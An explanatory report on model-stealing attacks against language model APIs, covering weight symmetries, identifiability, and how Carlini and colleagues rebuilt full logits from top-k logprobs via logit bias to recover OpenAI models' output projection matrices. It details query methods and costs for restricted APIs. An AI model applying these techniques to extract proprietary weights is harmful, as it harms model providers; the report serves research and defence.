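# Recovering a language model's weights from its logits, and how that differs from copying its behaviour

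## Language models, query interfaces and two kinds of copy

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that training adjusts. Some developers publish their models' weights. Others, including OpenAI and Google, keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface). Customers send text and get text back, sometimes with a few of the model's probabilities.

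An outsider who doesn't steal the file can copy such a model in two ways. One is to compute the weights from the outputs, like solving a set of equations for its unknowns. The other is distillation, which means training a second model on the outputs of the first until the two behave alike. The first method raises the question of whether anyone can compute a language model's weights from queries. The second raises the question of whether a model that behaves like the original also shares its internals, meaning the weights and the patterns of activity they produce.

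For very simple models both questions have easy answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, started the study of copying through commercial prediction services, and their plainest case was logistic regression. Such a model multiplies each input feature by a weight, adds a constant, and turns the sum s into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An attacker who sees p can undo the last step, since log(p/(1 − p)) = s, and so each query yields one linear equation in the unknown weights. Suppose there is a single feature x. If the service returns 0.269 for x = 0 and 0.731 for x = 1, then s is −1 and +1, so the constant is −1 and the weight is 2. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 random queries almost always suffice. On Amazon's service the team copied a model of this type with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed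 with the target on every input they tested. (They had trained the target themselves, in their own account.)

If no input feature is redundant, two logistic regressions with the same outputs have the same weights, so copying the model's behaviour also copies its weights. A language model has many layers of computation between input and output, and different weights can produce the same outputs, so copying its behaviour does not necessarily recover its weights.

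### From a prompt to the next token

OpenAI uses the prompt "Once upon a" in a help article, and a model will very likely continue it with " time". Most current language models process such a prompt with a transformer, a network design from 2017.

The software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, each with an ID number. A leading space changes the token. In OpenAI's example, " time" with a leading space is token 640, and "time" without one is token 2435. The model then looks up each token's input embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training, which turns the prompt into a sequence of vectors. The number of entries in each vector is the hidden dimension, h. The model also needs information about word order, which some designs add to the vectors at this stage and others bring in later.

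The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. The layer multiplies each vector by three weight matrices to get three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update the position of " a", the layer takes the dot product of that position's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier token. It divides these products by the square root of the number of entries in a key, then converts the results into positive shares that sum to 1. The layer averages the values using those shares, multiplies the average by another matrix, and passes the result to the position. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

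The second part is a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a fixed non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. In small networks this function is often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, while large language models mostly use smoother functions. Both parts add their result to the vector they started from (a residual connection), and normalisation steps rescale the vectors.

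After the last layer, only the vector at the final position matters for the next token. This is the final hidden state. The model multiplies it by the output projection matrix W, which has one row per token in the vocabulary and h columns. The result is one real number per token, the token's logit. A high logit means a likely token. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, compress the whole process into one line:

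probabilities = softmax(W · g(p))

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the final hidden state, and softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. The function g includes everything from the embeddings to the last layer. The output projection matrix W is large but makes up a small share of the model's weights. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the hidden size h is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so W holds about 131 million numbers, roughly 2% of the total.

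Finally, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. Users can often set a temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

### Logits, probabilities and the missing constant

The softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens, and two models whose logits differ by exactly 3 throughout:

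| Token | Logit, first model | Logit, second model | Probability (both) | Logprob (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " time" | 2 | 5 | 0.665 | −0.408 |
| " midnight" | 1 | 4 | 0.245 | −1.408 |
| " hill" | 0 | 3 | 0.090 | −2.408 |

Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by e^c, which cancels. Probabilities therefore determine the differences between logits but not their overall level. The same is true of logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities, which most APIs report instead. A logprob is the logit minus log Σ e^z, where the sum runs over the logits z of the whole vocabulary. The subtracted term is 2.408 for the first model and 5.408 for the second, but the output is the same for both.

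*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) describes this geometrically: all logit vectors on the same diagonal line map to the same distribution. The paper picks a standard point on each line by subtracting the average logprob from every logprob. In the example, this gives (1, 0, −1) whichever model produced the numbers. The loss is one number per query, which is small because the vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens. The missing number does not affect which token the software draws.

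### What an API returns

How much a query gives away depends on the interface. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, ranked the possibilities for image classifiers, from the most likely label alone up to raw logits. For language models the order, starting from the most informative, is:

- Raw logits for the whole vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model with such an API in 2024 and studied the case as a stepping stone.
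- Logprobs for the whole vocabulary. These carry the same information apart from the shared constant.
- Top-k logprobs, the values for the k most likely tokens. Everything outside the list collapses into a single remainder. With k = 20 and a vocabulary of 100,000, one sum stands in for 99,980 probabilities.
- The chosen token only, with no numbers attached.

Repeated sampling can recover some of the information that the last interface does not return, but it takes many more queries. Estimating the 0.090 probability of " hill" with a standard error of 0.003 takes about 10,000 draws from the same prompt, whereas a logprob gives the value in one query. A token with a probability of one in a million will probably not appear in those draws. Tramèr and colleagues also needed more queries to copy models that returned only labels. They could still match the target on more than 99% of the input space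 for several types of model, but this took up to 100 times as many queries as with confidence values.

Many APIs have also offered a control called logit bias, which lets the user add an amount to the logit of a chosen token before the softmax. For example, a bias of −100 on tokens 640 and 2435 in practice stops the model from continuing "Once upon a" with either form of "time". Logit bias also weakens the ranking above, because a user can push an unlisted token into the top-k list and read its value.

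Suppose an API lists only the top two logprobs per query. For the toy model, it returns " time" and " midnight". Adding a bias of 3 to " hill" changes the logits to (2, 1, 3), so the API lists " hill" at −0.408 and " time" at −1.408. The logprob of " hill" is now 1 higher than that of " time", and subtracting the bias gives −2, the original difference between their logits. With only three tokens, the missing probability could also be found by subtracting the other two from 1, but this would not work with 100,000 tokens. An attacker can repeat the biased query for each token in the vocabulary to turn top-k logprobs into full ones. Carlini and colleagues used logits reconstructed this way to recover the output projection matrices of two OpenAI models.

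Providers have since moved their newest models towards the bottom of the ranking. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, still lists logit biases between −100 and 100 and logprobs for up to 20 top tokens, but warns that support differs by model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the logprob settings from any request with a reasoning effort other than "none". The smaller GPT-6 Luna supports "none", but the recent flagships GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers have to leave those settings out of every request to them.

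Google seems to have dropped logprobs from its newer Gemini models within about a year of introducing them. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI cloud platform in July 2025. Later a developer, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, reported on Google's developer forum that the feature worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but failed with the two newer models. Someone replied that this was intended behaviour for all 3.X models. The reply shows no affiliation, so it is weaker evidence than product documentation would be, but it is consistent with what the developer saw.

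### What counts as a copy

Jagielski and colleagues distinguish two motives for copying a model. In theft, the attacker wants a working model without paying to develop it, so a copy that does the job well may be enough. In reconnaissance, the attacker uses the copy to prepare a further attack on the original. An attacker who searches the copy for inputs that will fool the original needs both models to make the same mistakes.

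A thief judges a copy by its accuracy on a task, which is the share of inputs on which it gives the correct answer. Fidelity is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the copy agrees with the target, whether or not the target is right. Suppose a target labels 90 of 100 images correctly. A copy that labels all 100 correctly has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity, while a copy that matches the target on all 100, including its ten errors, has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity. No copy can reach 100% on both measures unless the target is perfect.

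A fidelity figure means little without the set of inputs and the test for agreement used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues measured every copy twice, once on data like the target's training data and once on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space, because a copy can match the target closely on the first and diverge on the second. Jagielski and colleagues counted two classifiers as agreeing when their top labels matched. That test is lenient for a language model. Suppose a copy of the toy model gives (0.600, 0.300, 0.100) where the target gives (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). Both give " time" the highest probability, so they count as agreeing. But their total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.065, and over a long text such gaps would lead to different continuations.

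Functional equivalence is the limit of fidelity, where copy and target give the same output on every possible input, including inputs that nobody would ever send. No finite set of test queries can establish this for networks in general. Jagielski and colleagues prove that checking equivalence is NP-hard (roughly, no known method solves every case in reasonable time) even for someone who has the weights of both networks. Claims of functional equivalence therefore rest on an argument about how the copy was made, while experiments measure fidelity. Carlini and colleagues define "fidelity" as functional equivalence on all inputs, but Jagielski and colleagues keep the terms separate, which is more helpful when a copy is good on some inputs and poor on others.

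Parameter recovery aims to obtain the weights themselves. It can be exact or approximate and, unlike the other goals, it can also be partial. An attacker who has computed only W knows something true about the target's internals but has no working copy. Distilling a student well produces a working copy without revealing those internals. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, judge complete parameter recovery impractical for models with billions of parameters, but accept that attackers can recover key components. They give no proof or experiment to support that judgement.

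Queries cannot determine a network's weights uniquely, because different weights can produce the same output for every input. In a ReLU network, for example, one can double the weights and bias that feed a neuron and halve the weights that lead out of it without changing any output. One can also reorder the neurons in a layer, or add a neuron that never contributes to the output. Jagielski and colleagues therefore dismiss exact recovery of every weight as a strawman and settle for any network that computes the same function as the target. They expect such a copy to let an attacker inspect the target's internal representations as well. How well this works depends on how much functionally equivalent networks differ internally. Rescaling a neuron's weights changes very little, but an unrelated network that happened to compute the same function could have completely different internal representations.

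## Which weights behaviour can determine

Even an attacker who could send every possible prompt and read every logit exactly could not fully determine a network's weights, because some changes to the weights, called weight symmetries, leave every output unchanged. For example, suppose a model computes y = a·b·x and the attacker learns from its outputs that y = 6x. The attacker then knows that a·b = 6, but no further query can reveal whether the weights are a = 2 and b = 3 or a = 1 and b = 6.

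A quantity is identifiable if the input-output function determines it, up to stated symmetries. Here the product a·b is identifiable, but the individual factors are not. An attacker using queries can do no better than find one of the equivalent weight settings. Transformers have several families of symmetries, and some leave much more about the weights undetermined than others.

### Reordering and rescaling hidden units

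A feed-forward network with one hidden layer computes W₂·σ(W₁x + b), where σ is the non-linear function. Each hidden unit has one row of W₁, one entry of b and one column of W₂. Swapping two units, together with their rows and columns, only changes the order of the terms in a sum. With P as a matrix that reorders entries:

W₂Pᵀ·σ(PW₁x + Pb) = W₂·σ(W₁x + b)

A layer with n units has n! orderings, which makes 6 for three units and more than 3.6 million for ten.

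Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the output unchanged, because ReLU(c·t) = c·ReLU(t). For example, 3·ReLU(2x − 1) = 6·ReLU(x − 0.5), and at x = 2 both sides equal 9. Each unit therefore adds one free scale factor to the class of weights that produce the same behaviour. Most of the smoother activation functions in large language models don't scale this way. But some of those models also multiply each unit's output by a linear function of the input, and a factor can then be moved between that function and the outgoing weights.

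### Queries, keys and rotary embeddings

An attention head computes its score for two vectors x and y as (W_Q x)·(W_K y), which equals xᵀW_QᵀW_K y. Now replace W_Q with A·W_Q and W_K with A^(−T)·W_K, where A is any invertible matrix and A^(−T) is the inverse of its transpose. The score becomes

xᵀW_Qᵀ·Aᵀ·A^(−T)·W_K y

and the two middle factors cancel. This is the a·b example again, with matrices in place of numbers. At best the outputs determine the product W_QᵀW_K. The same trick works on the matrix that produces a head's values and the matrix that later multiplies their average. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, a 2026 paper, points out the contrast with feed-forward units: a single unit can only change scale, while a head's output can undergo any invertible transformation.

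With a head dimension of 128 and a hidden dimension of 4,096, which are common sizes, A contains 16,384 free numbers, while W_Q and W_K together contain about a million.

The way many current models encode word order restricts A. Rotary position embeddings rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on the token's position. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) writes this as a block-diagonal rotation matrix R_t for position t. For a query at position s and a key at position t, the score is xᵀW_Qᵀ·R_(t−s)·W_K y, so the tokens' positions affect it only through the distance between them. Inserting A turns the middle factor into Aᵀ·R_(t−s)·A^(−T). If W_Q and W_K have full rank, the scores stay the same only if this equals R_(t−s) at every distance, which requires A to commute with the rotations (the order of multiplication must not matter).

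The rotations act on pairs of entries, and each pair rotates at its own speed, so A cannot mix one pair with another. Within a pair, A can only rotate and scale. This leaves two free numbers per pair, or 128 per head instead of 16,384. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) reports a complete description of the symmetries of multi-head attention with rotary embeddings, which form a subgroup of the symmetries without them. According to the same paper, older sinusoidal encodings don't restrict the symmetries, because they are only added to the input vectors before attention.

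### Rotating the hidden state

The hidden state, which runs through the whole network, also has a symmetry. Carlini and colleagues use this symmetry to prove that no attack on the logits can extract the output projection matrix W exactly (their Lemma 4.2(ii)).

The proof is easiest to follow in a transformer without normalisation steps. Because of the residual connections, the final state g(p) is a sum of contributions. Let S be any invertible h × h matrix. Suppose we multiply by S every matrix whose result is added to the hidden state, including the embeddings, and replace every matrix F that acts on the hidden state with F·S⁻¹. Wherever the old network had a state x, the new one has S·x, so a layer that computed F·x now computes F·S⁻¹·S·x = F·x. The output projection matrix becomes W·S⁻¹ and the final state becomes S·g(p), so the logits are still W·g(p).

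Normalisation breaks this argument for most choices of S. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common methods, divides a vector by its length, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, the vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). If S doubles the first entry, the vector becomes (6, 4), normalisation gives (0.83, 0.55), and undoing the doubling gives (0.42, 0.55) instead of (0.6, 0.8). If S is instead a quarter turn, the vector becomes (−4, 3), normalisation gives (−0.8, 0.6), and turning back gives the correct (0.6, 0.8). The construction works when S is orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection, because these maps preserve length. RMSNorm also multiplies each entry by a learned gain, which the proof compensates for in the next matrix.

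LayerNorm subtracts the average of the entries before it divides. The map must then also preserve this centring, so it has to send the vector of all ones either to itself or to its negative. The number of free choices in S depends on the normalisation as follows:

| Normalisation | Maps that the proof allows | Free numbers | With h = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix | h² | 16,777,216 |
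| RMSNorm | Orthogonal matrices | h(h − 1)/2 | 8,386,560 |
| LayerNorm | Orthogonal matrices that keep the all-ones vector, up to sign | (h − 1)(h − 2)/2 | 8,382,465 |

Because LLaMA 7B uses RMSNorm, even a perfect attack would leave the equivalent of 6% of the entries in its W undetermined. Lemma 4.2(ii) gives only a lower bound on this ambiguity. Carlini and colleagues argue that, under idealised assumptions, logits determine W up to an orthogonal matrix. Their practical algorithm recovers W only up to an unknown invertible matrix G, returning W·G.

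### Typical weights and exceptional weights

The symmetries described so far exist for all values of the weights. Other ambiguities appear only when the weights satisfy some special condition, and it matters whether an impossibility result depends on such a condition.

In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker with block-level access, who can feed any vectors into a single attention component. They merged each head's query and key matrices into one matrix M_h, and everything applied to its values into one vector v_h. The component returns one number, the sum of the heads' outputs. With a single head, the attacker's queries determine M and v whenever v isn't zero. With several heads, different parameters can produce the same function (Proposition 7.1).

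The proof gives every head the same matrix M, so all heads distribute their attention identically and the output depends only on the sum of the vectors v_h. For example, two heads with vectors 0.5b and 0.5b produce the same output on every input as two heads with 0.9b and 0.1b. Bhattamishra and colleagues conclude that guarantees like the single-head one need additional assumptions. They show that it is sufficient to assume the heads operate in mutually orthogonal subspaces, in which case the function determines the heads up to their order.

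But two heads that start from different random numbers will almost never have exactly equal matrices after training. Although Proposition 7.1 is correct, its proof does not establish anything about typical weights.

In *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, Kim and Kim (2026) merge all heads that share a matrix by adding their vectors, then discard any group whose sum is zero. They prove that two components give the same outputs exactly when their merged lists agree, and that inputs of three tokens are enough to establish this. If no two heads share a matrix and no v_h is zero, the merged list is the original list, so the function determines every pair (M_h, v_h) up to order. This result does not require orthogonal subspaces. The separate query, key and value matrices remain unidentifiable because A cancels.

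A simple family of inputs shows why two heads' contributions can be told apart unless their matrices are equal. Each input is one altered token followed by m copies of another token. Compared with the output for a single copy, head h adds c_h·r_h/(m + r_h), where r_h depends on M_h and c_h on v_h. If two heads both have r = 1, their contributions total (c₁ + c₂)/(m + 1), so the outputs determine only the sum of c₁ and c₂. If one head has r = 1 and the other r = 2, the total is c₁/(m + 1) + 2c₂/(m + 2), and no change in c₂ can offset a change in c₁ for every m.

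Identifiability assumes exact outputs, though. Kim and Kim also show that the ratio of the error in the weights to the error in the outputs has no upper bound across all pairs of distinct heads, so at any given precision, some identifiable heads cannot be recovered.

Much less is known about deep networks. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, from January 2026, states that identifiability has not been established in general for deep feed-forward or deep attention networks, and calls the case of non-linear attention an open problem. Konda (2026), in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention*, has since settled one version, for stacks of single-head attention layers without feed-forward parts, residual connections or a causal mask (the rule that a token cannot attend to later ones). For almost all weights, meaning that a random draw satisfies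 the theorem with probability 1, the function such a stack computes determines the product of all the value matrices and each layer's query-key product, expressed in the coordinates of the original input.

Konda's proof starts from inputs in which all tokens are equal. Attention then averages identical vectors, so the output depends only on the value matrices. Konda next moves the tokens apart by a small amount ε. The first layer shifts the average of the tokens by order ε², but shrinks the differences between them to order ε³. The second layer receives these smaller differences, so its effect on the average begins at order ε⁶. The third and fourth layers' effects begin at orders ε¹⁸ and ε⁵⁴. Because each layer's effect begins at a different order, one can work out the layers in turn, subtracting the effects of those already known.

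The same exponents show that this is far from an attack. With ε = 0.1, the fourth layer's effect would be around 10⁻⁵⁴ unless its coefficient were enormous, while standard 64-bit arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits. Konda proves that an attacker who relies on derivatives at the zero input needs the 55th derivative for a four-layer stack. Other inputs may well be more sensitive. The theorem also leaves out a language model's residual connections, feed-forward parts and multiple heads, so it does not establish identifiability for whole transformers.

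### Weights on a coarse grid

A reordered, rescaled or rotated copy produces the same logits as the original on every prompt, apart from rounding errors, so the ambiguity does not matter to someone who only wants to run the model. An attacker might still want the developer's exact weights, and the way developers store them could help the attacker recover them.

Developers often quantise models, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Four bits allow only 16 values, so the weights lie on a coarse grid, and most rotations move them off it. Suppose the grid consists of whole numbers and W has a row (1, 2). A 45-degree rotation changes the row to (−0.71, 2.12), so an attacker who knows about the grid can rule out the rotated matrix. Some rotations keep a particular row on the grid, such as the one that takes (5, 0) to (3, 4), but the same rotation would have to do this for tens of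 thousands of rows at once. Reordering the columns always keeps the rows on the grid, and so does flipping a column's sign if the grid is symmetric around zero. In principle, the grid could narrow an infinite class of matrices down to one, apart from the order and signs of its columns.

Finding that matrix is much harder than recognising it. An attacker who has W·G knows that every column of the true W is a combination of the columns of W·G, and must find combinations whose entries all lie on the grid. Any h suitably chosen entries of a column determine the rest, but with 16 possible values per entry and h = 4,096, there are 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ guesses to try.

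No shortcut is likely to work in every case, because the search is NP-hard in general. It includes, as a special case, the partition problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. For example, the vectors that satisfy 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ = 0 form a three-dimensional space, just as the combinations of three columns would. When the grid has only the values 1 and −1, a grid vector in this space splits the numbers 4, 3, 2 and 1 into two groups with equal sums. One such vector is (1, −1, −1, 1), because 4 + 1 = 3 + 2. A method that could find a grid vector in any such space, or report that none exists, would solve the partition problem for any list of whole numbers.

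NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the matrices that training produces may be easier. The attacker would also need to recover W·G with errors well below the grid spacing, and the approach fails if the developer quantises the other layers but not W. Carlini and colleagues ran their attack on 8-bit and 4-bit versions of LLaMA 7B to see whether rounding would hide the hidden dimension, and they found the same dimension with the same number of queries. They did not use the grid to narrow down W.

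### Directions the model never uses

Some ambiguities go deeper than a choice of coordinates, because the outputs carry no information at all about certain weights. Suppose no prompt ever produces a final hidden state with a component along some direction u. Then uᵀg(p) = 0 for every prompt p, and

(W + a·uᵀ)·g(p) = W·g(p)

for any vector a. The part of W that acts on u could be anything.

GPT-2 Small, an early open model from OpenAI, comes close to this. Its hidden dimension is 768, but the attack by Carlini and colleagues measured 757. They examined the final hidden states from 10,000 queries and found that, at the model's default precision, the states spanned only 757 dimensions. In 64-bit arithmetic they spanned all 768, about a dozen of them very weakly. The missing dimensions were therefore present in the exact function but too weak to survive at the default precision.

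Some attention weights can have no effect on the output, so behaviour cannot determine them. In the single-head case of Bhattamishra and colleagues, the output is always zero if v is zero, and M could then be any matrix. One layer can also make the query-key products of later layers impossible to recover. If a layer in one of Konda's stacks has a query-key product of zero, it spreads its attention evenly, and every position receives the same average. All later layers then average identical vectors, which gives the same result whatever their query-key products are. Konda notes that neither more inputs nor higher precision can resolve this. In a real transformer, a single such layer would lose less information because residual connections carry each position's own vector past it.

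These attention failures need exact zeros or other equally special values. In a plain stack of ReLU layers, a similar failure can occur over a wide range of weights. The outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative, so if a unit in the next layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, its input is always negative and its output is always zero. The output stays zero if those weights change slightly, so queries cannot determine them or the weights that lead out of the unit.

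An attacker can fill such gaps with arbitrary numbers and still have a copy that matches on every prompt. If someone later edits the original, the attacker can make exactly the same change in a rotated copy by applying the rotation to the edit. This doesn't work for the part of W that acts on u. If further training pushes the hidden state along u, the original's logits will depend on weights that the attacker could only guess.

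## Recovering the last weight matrix from logits

The output projection matrix W is the easiest part of a transformer for an outsider to recover because it acts last, and Carlini and colleagues based their attack on this. Most earlier extraction attacks worked forwards from a network's input and relied on changing the input by tiny amounts, which isn't possible when the input consists of whole tokens. An attacker who starts from the output can use random prompts instead, provided that they produce sufficiently varied hidden states.

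### Counting the hidden dimension

Assume for now that the API returns the whole logit vector, W·g(p), for each prompt p. Every logit vector is then a sum of the same h columns of W, with the entries of the hidden state g(p) as coefficients. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 and a hidden dimension of 4,096 returns 100,000 logits per prompt, but its logit vectors can vary in at most 4,096 independent directions.

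Take a toy model with h = 2 and four tokens, where W has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Three prompts produce these hidden states and logits:

| Hidden state | Logits |
|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 3) |

The attacker sees only the right-hand column. The third logit vector equals the second minus the first, so it adds no new direction, and neither will any later one. The attacker concludes that h is 2.

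If the columns of a matrix Q are n logit vectors and the columns of H are the n corresponding hidden states, then Q = W·H, and the rank of Q (its number of linearly independent columns) is at most h. The rank equals h when W and H both have rank h, which requires at least h prompts.

With thousands of columns, the attacker finds the rank by singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors Q into U·Σ·Vᵀ. The columns of U are perpendicular directions in the space of logits, and Σ contains a singular value for each direction, which measures how strongly the logit vectors extend that way. In the toy case the singular values are 6.71, 3.87 and 0. If rounding had shifted each logit by up to 0.001, the last value might be 0.003 instead, and counting the non-zero values would wrongly give a rank of 3. Carlini and colleagues therefore look for the largest ratio between one singular value and the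 next. With the rounded logits, the first value is less than 2 times the second, and the second is more than 1,000 times the third, so the method still gives a rank of 2.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" illustrates the method on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension h of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, all the singular values were substantial, so the attack could not find h. With more prompts, the number of substantial values stopped growing. The attacker doesn't need logits for the whole vocabulary, since the logits of slightly more than h tokens will almost always have the same rank as the full set.

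Subtracting the average logit vector from every response before counting dimensions shows whether the model uses LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm's centring step removes one dimension from the final hidden states, but the learned bias that usually follows shifts them all by the same vector, so they still span h dimensions. The subtraction cancels this shift, and the count falls by one. With RMSNorm the count stays the same. Carlini and colleagues saw the count fall in ada and babbage, two older OpenAI models, but not in Gopher-7B, whose published design combines RMSNorm with biases.

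### From a subspace to W·G

The same decomposition gives W up to an unknown matrix. Keep only the h directions with substantial singular values. Since Q equals both W·H and U·Σ·Vᵀ, multiplying each expression by V on the right gives

U·Σ = W·(H·V)

The attacker can compute the left side. On the right, H·V is an h × h matrix that depends on hidden states the attacker has never seen. If we call this matrix G, the attacker has W·G.

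In the toy case it is simpler to skip the SVD and use the first two logit vectors as columns. G then consists of the first two hidden states, (1, 2) and (3, 1):

| Token | Row of W | Row of W·G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (3, 4) |
| 4 | (1, −1) | (−1, 2) |

In both W and W·G, row 3 is the sum of rows 1 and 2, and row 4 is their difference. But the lengths of the rows and the angles between them differ. The first two rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1, while those of W·G are 45 degrees apart and have lengths 3.16 and 2.24.

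An attacker who knew the hidden states H could remove G. For example, if a developer takes a public model and trains only a new last layer, an attacker can run the public part to get H and then solve Q = W·H for W. Carlini and colleagues credit a 2021 attack of this kind to Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues. When the whole model is private, the attacker can't compute H this way, and the model's symmetries make it impossible to remove G completely.

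### Tests on open models

Carlini and colleagues first ran the attack on six models with public weights, where they could check the answers:

| Model | True hidden dimension | Recovered dimension | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
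| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

GPT-2 Small is the only clear miss, and 757 is the number of dimensions that its hidden states effectively use at the default precision.

The last column is the root-mean-square difference between the true W and the recovered matrix, after the researchers used the true W to find the best correction for G. This correction alone could not make the errors so small. For LLaMA 65B, it has only 8,192 adjustable numbers to fit the 32,000 equations from each column of W. A random 8,192-dimensional subspace would account for about a quarter of the variance in W, so errors this small mean that the attack found the right subspace.

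For comparison, Carlini and colleagues give an error of 2 × 10⁻² for randomly initialised weights, which they describe as 100 to 500 times higher than the error of their reconstruction. But the ratio calculated from the table is only about 30 to 50 for the two GPT-2 models, and between 250 and 670 for the other four.

These are accurate copies of a small part of each model. In LLaMA 65B, W contains 32,000 × 8,192 numbers, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the weights. G accounts for 67 million unknowns, so the attack determines the equivalent of about 195 million numbers, or 0.3%. The method can't recover the next layer back because it lies behind a non-linear step.

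### Rebuilding logits from top-5 logprobs

OpenAI's API returned only the logprobs of the five most likely tokens, so an attacker first had to rebuild the full logit vector for each prompt. The API let users bias up to 300 tokens per query.

Let R be the most likely token for some prompt. The attacker gives four other tokens the same bias B, large enough to bring them into the top five next to R. For each of them, say token i, the API returns a logprob y_i along with R's logprob y_R. Both contain the same unknown normalising term L, the logarithm of the sum over the biased vocabulary:

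y_R = z_R − L

y_i = z_i + B − L

Subtracting the second line from the first removes L:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

In the three-token example from the start of the report, where the bias was 3, this gives −1.408 + 0.408 + 3 = 2, the true gap between " time" and " hill".

Each query gives four new logits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 25,000 queries per prompt. The attacker must repeat this for more than h prompts, where h is the hidden dimension. For ada, with a hidden dimension of 1,024 and a vocabulary of about 50,000, this takes about 51 million logits and 13 million queries, consistent with the researchers' figure of fewer than 20 million queries.

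The rebuilt logits are measured relative to the logit of a reference token R, which can differ between prompts. Subtracting each logit vector's average from its entries removes this inconsistency. The attacker then recovers the weight matrix W with its average row subtracted from every row, which gives the same probabilities as the original W.

OpenAI charged by the token, and the simplest query used one input token and one output token to get four logits. GPT-3.5 Turbo also added about seven tokens of overhead per query. To spread this cost over more logits, Carlini and colleagues gave one token, x, a large bias and the four target tokens a slightly smaller one. The model then produced x repeatedly, and at every step the API returned the logprobs of x and the four targets. One query therefore yielded four logits for the original prompt, four for the prompt followed by x, four for the prompt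 followed by two copies of x, and so on. With ten output tokens, the cost for GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 2.25 tokens per logit to 0.45.

### Working with less information

Carlini and colleagues also designed attacks for more restrictive APIs. In one, the API returns only the top token's logprob, and the only biases allowed are 0 and −1. Lowering another token's logit by 1 slightly reduces the total that the softmax divides by, so the top token's probability rises. In the three-token example, a bias of −1 on " hill" raises the logprob of " time" from −0.408 to −0.349. With y as the top logprob before the bias and y′ as the one after it, the biased token's probability is

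p = (e^(y − y′) − 1) / (e^(−1) − 1)

For a token with a probability of one in a million, the change is only about 0.0000006, so rounding easily hides it.

An attacker can estimate the gaps between logits even if the API doesn't return logprobs. At temperature 0, the API returns the token with the highest logit after biases are added, so the smallest bias that makes it return a given token equals the gap between that token's logit and the top one. A binary search can narrow down this bias. For example, suppose the logit for " hill" is 2 below the top. The API returns " hill" with biases of 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 but not 1.5625, so six queries place the gap between 1.56 and 3.13.

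Biasing many tokens at once is more efficient. If token k wins, then z_k + b_k is at least z_j + b_j for every other token j, where b is the bias on each token, so a single answer gives hundreds of inequalities. The best version chooses biases that make each token about equally likely to win. Carlini and colleagues measured the methods as follows, where the precision is the number of bits on which the true and recovered logits agree:

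| Information returned | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-5 logprobs | Reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| Top-5 logprobs | Five unknowns per query, no reference | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top-1 logprob | Biases of 0 or −1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Chosen token only | Binary search, one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Chosen token only | Many tokens at once | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Chosen token only | Many tokens at once, balanced biases | 18.0 | 3.7 |

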